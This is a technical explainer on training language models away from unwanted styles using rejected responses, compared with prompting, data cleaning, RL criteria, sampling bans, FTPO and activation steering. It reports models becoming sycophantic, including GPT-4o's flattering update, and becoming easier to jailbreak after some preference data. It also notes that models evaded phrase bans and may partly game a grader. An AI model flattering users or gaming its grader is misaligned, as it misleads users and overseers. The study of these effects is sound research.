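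A second method ranked pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would favour the chosen response over the rejected one. With OLMo's own training settings, a model trained on the 25,000 highest-ranked pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

The signal seems to be weak in each pair but spread across many pairs. Random samples of the Qwen pairs gave rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. A few thousand anti-examples might therefore transmit little of the signal. But a trainer with a small set may use more passes or a higher learning rate, which could strengthen it.

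### Length as an unintended lesson

Length is a much easier difference to see, and researchers have known about it for longer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that when the chosen responses are systematically longer, DPO's gradient encourages longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the scores implied by a DPO-trained model correlated only weakly with length on data like its training pairs. They found a substantial correlation on answers the model wrote itself, so a trainer who looked only at the pairs could miss the bias.

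Park and colleagues' remedy, R-DPO, adds a length term to the DPO objective, as *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes. If each token costs $\alpha$, the quantity inside the logistic function becomes

$$\beta(g_w-g_l)+\alpha(n_w-n_l)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the two responses' gains and $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their lengths. A pair with a longer chosen response starts with a higher value, so it has less influence on training.

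For pairs that target padding, the term works in the wrong direction. With the 55-word plain reply, the 121-word padded one and $\alpha$ at 0.01 per word, the formula starts at −0.66, which raises the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.66, so training would push even harder towards short answers.

R-DPO can overshoot on ordinary data too. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested it on MultiPref, a set of human-judged pairs. Standard DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 in one with 8 billion. R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the increase, but it also reversed the bias, so the models preferred the shorter response in a pair.

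*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of teaching models new facts, shows the danger for padding pairs most directly. Its chosen responses were short and its rejected ones long. On multiple-choice questions, DPO produced answers of about 15 words, compared with 28 for a model that had only read the new material. The paper explains that lowering the probability of long, correct responses also made the model less likely to give its reasons. The paper's corrected method made answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best point in training and 382 at the end, and the longest ones mostly repeated a sentence or two.

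Reward models show a similar reversal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models, whose training data had been curated to discourage verbosity, penalise long answers and can score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. Balancing the lengths in the data with counter-pairs seems safer than relying on a correction in the loss. The trainer should then recheck the other features, because *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one bias can shift training pressure to another.

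### Style rules that spread too far

A model can also apply the intended lesson where it doesn't belong. In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues studied rules that hold only in some contexts, such as avoiding emojis in emails to one's boss. They wrote 50 rules and had GPT-4 write 50 more. GPT-4 also wrote prompts to which each rule applied. Mistral 7B answered these prompts, then revised its answers to follow the rule. The researchers used the revised answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

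DPO on these pairs changed the model's behaviour well beyond the rule's scope. The researchers' own method, C3PO, adds two sets of prompts to which the rule does not apply:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in scope})+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out of scope})+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near scope})$$

The out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the rule, while the near-scope prompts resemble ones where it applies. For example, if the rule is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a near-scope prompt might ask whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. On both sets, the model learns to imitate its own original answers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how strongly it does so.

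| Method | Rule followed where it applies (higher is better) | Change where it does not apply (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| SFT on the revisions | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| DPO on the pairs | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The two columns aren't on the same scale. In the first, answers that follow the rule less well than the original model's lower a method's score. The second is the average size of the change, regardless of direction. So DPO's 0.517 doesn't mean its model followed the rules more often where they didn't apply than where they did. Some of the change could be erratic behaviour from a model that training had damaged.

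SFT on the revisions did better than DPO on both measures, which suggests that adding rejected responses doesn't always help to teach a style. But C3PO also used rejected responses and did better than SFT on both. Without the extra prompts, DPO had no examples of when a rule doesn't apply.

Whether spreading is a fault depends on the rule. Most trainers would be glad if a model that learned to drop "Great question!" from baking advice also dropped it from tax advice. But a model that learned to leave sympathy out of ordinary baking advice should still offer it to someone baking for a funeral. Stephan and colleagues' remedy also needs a change here, because the model's original answers to near-scope prompts may open with boilerplate, and imitating those answers would teach the model to use it again. An editor should first remove the boilerplate from them and keep the sympathy.

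### Side effects of a trained character

A character has many traits, so it has more ways to affect behaviour the trainer didn't mean to change. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous manuscript, tested the 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained, one for each of their characters.

The models answered moral dilemmas, and other models judged which of two answers better fitted a given character's constitution. The judges weren't told which model wrote each answer. The study converted their choices into scores on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means a tenfold ratio in the underlying score. On average, training on a character raised the model's score for that character by 156 points.

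Training for sarcasm had the most worrying side effect. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the untrained model on a constitution for misaligned behaviour, while the model trained on that constitution gained only 115. Every character except "goodness" itself, even "loving", lowered the score for goodness.

A sarcastic reply to a moral dilemma can sound callous without being harmful advice, so the judges may have reacted partly to tone. But prompting the untrained model to be sarcastic didn't produce the same link, and the judges took those answers as an obvious performance. The study covers only one small model, and its judges included models trained to be misaligned, which is listed in the manuscript as a weakness.

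The SFT that followed the preference training could explain some of these effects. But for the loving character, the study also tested versions saved during training, and preference training alone had already raised the loving score and lowered the goodness score. The study didn't separate the effect of the character from the effect of having different writers for the chosen and rejected responses.

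### Testing whether the two sides are too easy to tell apart

Some unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses can be detected before training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of preference pairs for safety training, using six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one dataset, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. A linear classifier could tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The DPO loss fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, but the trained models were still easy to jailbreak.

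Averaged over the six models, jailbreak prompts succeeded 54% of the time after this training, compared with 14% when each model wrote both sides and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. This comparison overstates how much it matters who wrote the answers, because only the second dataset used a reward model to check which answer was safer. When the same reward model picked from the answers of 11 models, the average was 22%. That is still worse than using one writer for both sides, but the gap is 8 points instead of 40.

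The researchers also tried to find which difference between the chosen and rejected responses made jailbreaks succeed more often. With human-approved chosen responses and a model's own rejected ones, jailbreaks succeeded 51% of the time. Matching the average lengths brought this to 49%, and removing stray formatting brought it to 60%. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so both changes could be noise. Evidently, pairs can match in length and format and still teach something unwanted.

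Across all the datasets, safety was best when the two sides were moderately easy to separate. That can't be a target for anti-examples as they stand, because a deliberate fault such as "Great question!" should make the sides very easy to separate. The trainer needs to know what remains without the fault:

1. Make a copy of each rejected response and delete the fault from it.
2. Train a simple classifier on 80% of the pairs to tell these cleaned copies from the chosen responses, using word counts, punctuation and length.
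3. Give it both texts from each remaining pair and have it pick the one from the rejected side. Chance is 50%, and with 500 pairs a result above about 55% is unlikely to be luck.
4. Look at which words or features the classifier relied on most.

If the rejected responses are exact copies of the chosen ones with a sentence added, the cleaned texts will be identical and the classifier will do no better than chance. If a model rewrote them, the classifier may detect that the rejected responses use "a few hours more" instead of "a few more hours", or have more commas. The trainer can then correct the pattern or have the same model rewrite both sides. This procedure adapts Wang and colleagues' test, and its value for style pairs is untested.

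The classifier is useful even when the same model wrote both responses in a pair, because differences between the two prompts used to generate them can still affect vocabulary or level of detail.

### Auditing the data with a model's internal features

A classifier based on words can't recognise a difference such as "more willing to help with dangerous requests" if the wording varies from pair to pair. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for such differences inside a model. This tool breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a refusal or a religious text. They ran OLMo 3's preference data through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and recorded which features were active for the chosen and rejected responses.

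Their audit groups related features and related pairs, then compares each group of pairs with the rest:

$$\Delta = \overline{u}_{\text{inside}} - \overline{u}_{\text{outside}}$$

Here $u$ is positive for a pair if the features appear more in the chosen response, and the bars denote averages. A large positive $\Delta$ means the data favours those features especially strongly for that kind of conversation. The subtraction removes differences found throughout the dataset, such as longer chosen responses. A trainer using anti-examples needs to see those differences, so the plain average of $u$ matters too.

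To check the predictions, the researchers trained the Llama model on the data with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predicted changes matched the actual ones closely for features across the whole dataset ($R^2$ = 0.9) and less closely for particular kinds of prompt ($R^2$ = 0.58). In the audit, the researchers found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become easier to jailbreak. They also found that the data encouraged flattering replies to speculative physics and links, most of them invented, in answers on sensitive topics.

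Bhalla and colleagues also targeted one formatting habit at a time (bold text, dashes, emojis, horizontal rules or tables) and tried to stop the model from learning it. Most of their methods also reduced the other habits, as if the model treated them all as one general style. A trainer who targets a single phrase should therefore measure related habits too, both those that are unwanted and those worth keeping.

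Bhalla and colleagues' audit would probably have missed what Blank and colleagues discovered, although both groups studied the same preference data. Bhalla and colleagues checked their predictions on prompts from the training data, where users almost never push back, and the change in OLMo 3 appeared only when users did. They also found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside physics, and DPO changed their model's scores on standard sycophancy tests only slightly. The two groups' results don't contradict each other, because Bhalla and colleagues' model was already very sycophantic on those tests before DPO.

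Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy. A trainer can check this by giving both writers the same pushback test before they produce the data. This should also work for other traits, but only those the trainer thinks to test.

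## How do rejected responses compare with other ways to remove a style?

Besides using preference pairs, a trainer who wants a model to stop writing "Great question!" can tell the model not to write it, delete it from the training data, penalise it during reinforcement learning, block it as the model writes, or adjust the model's internal activations. Because few experiments compare these methods directly with rejected responses, much of the comparison depends on how each method works and what it requires.

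### Instructions and examples in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt is easy to write and takes effect immediately, but whether it works depends on the model. In Castricato and colleagues' test, telling a model to avoid a topic worked on GPT-4 but not on the original OpenHermes. Both models are now old, and no one seems to have published a similar test of stock phrases on a current model. *Antislop* warns that listing banned words in the prompt has limited effect and may backfire, but its only evidence is Castricato and colleagues' study. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's output less than further training does. Stephan and colleagues found that models can also apply prompted rules to cases where they don't belong.

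A prompt can also include a rejected response. In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 a sample question with a good answer and a worse one, both labelled, and then asked for a good answer to a new question. In some runs, the model first had to describe how the two sample answers differed. The worse answer was either a low-rated reply from a web forum or the model's own answer to the sample question.

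The table shows GPT-4's results with its own answers as the bad examples. For the two forums, GPT-4 also scored each output. For the three styles, the figure is the output's similarity to a reference answer in the target style.

| Prompt | Cooking forum | Reddit | Funny or serious | Concise or detailed | British or American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
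| Two good answers | 0.582 | 0.590 | 0.624 | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| One good, one bad | 0.590 | 0.671 | 0.611 | 0.855 | 0.821 |
| One good, one bad, then analysis | 0.607 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 0.853 | 0.824 |

The second and third rows both use two sample answers, so comparing them roughly tests whether an extra bad example helps more than an extra good one. The bad example did better in four of the five columns. But with the older GPT-3, two good answers worked better for two of the three styles. For concise or detailed answers, one kind of bad example lowered GPT-3's similarity from 0.849 to 0.817, which is below its result with no examples. A weaker model may copy a bad example just because it is in the prompt.

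The large gain on Reddit is doubtful. The judge's prompt also contained good and bad answers, which could have biased the judge towards outputs from prompts of the same kind. When a separate model trained on Reddit votes scored GPT-4's outputs, the gain was small: 0.665 with one good and one bad answer in the prompt, compared with 0.656 with two good answers.

Gao and Das report that the models' own answers worked about as well as low-rated human replies, and sometimes better. When the prompt also asked for an analysis, the models' own answers were slightly ahead on Reddit for all three models, by 0.005 to 0.011, but behind on the cooking forum for two of the three. Gao and Das suggest that people often downvote a reply for being rude, which ChatGPT rarely is, whereas a model's own answer shows that model's actual faults. The same reasoning supports using on-policy rejected responses in training.

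The main drawback of prompting is that every request has to include the examples. The plain and boilerplate sourdough replies total 120 words, so ten such pairs would add 1,200 words to each prompt, before counting the questions. The model can condense the pairs into a short instruction, but Gao and Das found that this alone did not work significantly better than ordinary good examples. Preference training uses the pairs during training, so later prompts don't have to include them. But a small trained model isn't always the better choice. In Cho and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Sonnet with examples in its prompt beat Mistral trained with DITTO.

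### Deleting the phrase from the training data

If a style fault is a fixed phrase, a trainer can search the training data for it and remove it before SFT, so the model has no examples of it to imitate. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* lists "Certainly" and "as an AI model built by" among the phrases that developers remove.

Cutting an unwanted phrase from the training answers is usually better than discarding every answer that contains it. If 60% of 10,000 answers open with boilerplate, discarding them leaves 4,000 answers, while cutting the openings keeps all 10,000. But cleaning the data mainly prevents a model from learning a habit. If the model already has the habit, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean answers reduces it only indirectly, by making other wording more likely, and this effect is weak when the phrase is rare.

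To train a model not to say "Great question!", a trainer can delete the phrase from the chosen responses in the preference data and leave it in the rejected ones. Every pair whose rejected response contains the phrase then trains the model against it. Deleting the phrase from both sides removes this training signal. Discarding every pair that contains the phrase would also throw away natural anti-examples, the pairs where only the rejected response had it to begin with.

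Little public work has measured how such cleaning affects tone. Lambert explains that developers adjust a model's personality in small steps that standard benchmarks often miss. Kim and Kim come closest, though they measured refusals rather than tone. Removing a stock apology from the training answers made Llama answer many more harmless requests, so deleting a phrase can change a model's behavior as well as its wording.

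### Criteria and penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a trainer can write the unwanted style into the rules for scoring answers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this in 2025 for its open model Kimi K2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, then compared them in pairs using written criteria. One criterion forbade opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and another forbade sentences that explain why the answer is good. A more general criterion penalised flattery.

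Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt and lowered that of the others. An answer that opened with praise therefore served as an on-policy rejected response, and nobody had to write or collect it. The criterion also covered wordings nobody had listed, such as "What a thoughtful thing to ask".

This approach is weaker against rare faults, because the model can learn only from faults that appear in its answers. If a model opens 2% of its answers with praise and writes eight answers per prompt, only about 15% of prompts produce any answer with that fault. A set of anti-examples can include the fault in every pair.

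Written criteria also have side effects. Moonshot warns that because its criteria discourage disclaimers and hedging, they may favour confident answers when doubt would be more appropriate. In the sourdough case, a critic might prefer "The flour is fine" to the more accurate "The flour is probably fine". Moonshot's published win rates measure overall preference, so they don't show how much the rule against praise changed K2's openings.

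How well a criterion works also depends on the judge that applies it. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could not reliably judge whether praise was excessive. Anti-examples can help with unreliable judges too, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used similar pairs to correct reward models.

#### GPT-4o and competing rewards

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The problem went beyond style, because the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

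The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. A penalty in reinforcement learning is weighed against every other reward, so changing one of those rewards later can undo the penalty's effect. Later training could also weaken what a model has learned from anti-examples, but the trainer chooses which answer is rejected, so users who enjoy flattery can't reverse that label.

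OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the change. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it could do in an evening, and then spent about a day restoring the earlier model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an early account of the episode, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

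#### A sycophancy score for GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials, the faster model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

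These are large reductions, but the new reward may not explain all of them, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same grader produced the scores used in training and testing. If it did, the model may have partly learned to satisfy that grader. The system card doesn't describe OpenAI's preference data, so we can't tell whether anti-examples played a part.

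Developers publish descriptions of the behaviour they want from their models. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* outlines two recent ones. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 has a section called "Use appropriate style", and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has sections on helpfulness and honesty. Lambert adds that outsiders can't see how much effort a company puts into making its models follow such a document.

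### Blocking a phrase as the model writes it

The simplest way to block a phrase is to ban its first token, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. *Antislop* gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic", so blocking it this way means banning "cat".

The sampler in *Antislop* waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

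$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

The strength $s$ runs from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which is in practice a complete ban. A strength of 0.2 divides the token's probability by 100. If a user asks for an essay about tapestries, "Tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next option, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, but "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely. The sampler excludes options less than 10% as likely as the top one, so the model still writes "Tapestry". The sampler can thus discourage a word without banning it where the user clearly needs it.

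In tests on creative writing, the sampler removed every banned phrase, and judged quality rose slightly. It can also block sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But it slows the model down, because the model has to rewrite text. With 1,000 banned patterns, a server produced 69% less text per second, and with 8,000 it produced 96% less. *Antislop* describes these as worst cases, and a list of a dozen greetings should slow the model far less.

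#### Training on a single token

To avoid the delay, *Antislop* also trains the ban into the model through Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each time the sampler steps back, it also records several acceptable alternatives, which all become chosen responses in the single-token training pairs. Including several makes it less likely that good options lose probability merely because the trainer left them out.

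The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\left(1,\;\max\left(0,\;\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the logit of alternative $c$ minus the logit of the rejected token, and $m$ is the lead the trainer wants. If $m$ is 2, an alternative that leads by 1 has a weight of 0.5, and one that leads by 2 has a weight of 0. In DPO, the weight approaches 0 but never reaches it. FTPO also penalises changes to the logits, especially those of tokens outside the pair, which should limit the squeezing effect.

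The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged stories of about 30,000 tokens. Diversity measures the variety of words, with the original model set at 100.

| Training | Banned patterns | Reduction in banned phrases (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
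| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

FTPO removed at least as many phrases as DPO and did much less damage. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it removed only 66% of the phrases because the researchers trained just the output layer to avoid damage.

The comparison is weak evidence against anti-examples, though. DPO trained on the same single-token pairs, with one alternative in each, so it never learned from a complete answer. The researchers also trained until the model preferred the chosen token in 85% of pairs. In a separate run, quality under DPO declined sharply only after that figure passed about 40%. A higher $\beta$ reduced the damage but also removed fewer phrases. The comparison also targeted thousands of phrases, while an ordinary set of anti-examples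 would target a few faults.

Even when they train well, token-level methods act only on strings and patterns that someone has listed. *Antislop* cites earlier work in which models got around bans through small spelling changes or related words. These methods also can't distinguish a useful contrast, such as "the proofing time, not the flour", from an empty one of the same form. A set of pairs and counter-pairs at least gives a model both cases to learn from.

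### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes what happens inside the network as the model writes. One version uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, it starts with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it, and the target model answers questions under both. The persona vector, $\mathbf{v}$, is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers, much like the directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues computed. During writing, the software adds a multiple of it to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at every token:

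$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The data resembles the opposite-prompt pairs in RLCD, but the contrast is stored in one vector instead of changing the model's weights. A trainer can adjust or remove the vector at any time, and the same weights can serve users who want different styles.

The strength of steering is hard to set. Too little has no effect, and Lambert cites research suggesting that beyond a certain point, more steering works less well. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, instead of one made for sycophancy. Selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a targeted vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. But the strength needed tuning for each task, and the study didn't test whether steering harmed the models'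 general abilities. It measured changes in logits, which are only indirect evidence of how the models would write an answer.

Lambert describes a more selective version by Lu and colleagues, who measured how closely a model's activations matched its usual assistant character and corrected them only when the match fell below a threshold. This reduced harmful replies in long, emotional conversations with little loss of ability. A trainer could try something similar with flattery, subtracting its vector only when activity in that direction is unusually high. This would leave plain answers unaffected, but no one seems to have tested it on a style fault.

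Steering can also help during fine-tuning. According to Lambert, adding a trait's vector can prevent a model from learning the trait, because the vector already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise teach. In principle, this could protect against the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in neutral-looking preference pairs, if the trainer knew to look for sycophancy.

#### A direct comparison

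Maiya and colleagues compared their character training (DPO followed by SFT) with system prompts and activation steering, using prompts meant to make the models drop the character. According to Lambert's summary, models given system prompts dropped it easily, steering gave inconsistent results across models, and the trained models usually kept the character. The trained models also wrote more coherently and less theatrically.

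This is the most relevant comparison available, but it tested whether a new character lasts, not whether an old fault disappears. The SFT stage may also explain part of the result. And persistence isn't always an advantage, because a model trained to avoid therapy-style phrasing should still be warmer when a user asks for sympathy.

### When rejected responses are worth the trouble

The methods differ most in what it takes to change a rule and what they cost once the model is in use.

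| Method | To change the rule | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or examples in the prompt | Edit the prompt | Longer input for every request |
| Cleaned training data | Edit the data and retrain | None |
| Criterion in reinforcement learning | Edit the criterion and retrain | None |
| Phrase-blocking sampler | Edit the list | Slower output |
| FTPO | Make new token pairs and retrain | None |
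| Activation steering | Change the vector or its strength | Small, but needs access to the activations |
| Rejected responses | Write new pairs and retrain | None |

Rejected responses are most useful for faults that people recognise more easily than they can define. An editor may know that a reply sounds condescending without being able to list the phrases that make it so. The editor can still rewrite 500 such replies and keep the originals as rejected responses, so that the model learns the pattern from the pairs. Filtering during sampling would require a list of phrases, and a critic would require a criterion, which may be too vague to apply consistently. However, the model may learn a different pattern from the one the editor had in mind.

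Preference training is usually more work than necessary for removing a fixed phrase. If the only problem is "I hope this helps!" at the end of answers, a find-and-replace can delete it from the training data, and a few lines of code can remove it from the output. Anti-examples become worthwhile if the model starts replacing the phrase with others that serve the same purpose.

Rules that change often are also better kept in a prompt than trained into the weights. A company that wants British spelling this month and a more formal tone next month can edit a prompt in minutes, whereas training in each change would mean writing and checking new preference pairs and running training again. Once a rule stops changing, the company can train the model with the prompted model's answers as chosen responses and the unprompted model's answers as rejected ones, then drop the instruction from the prompt.
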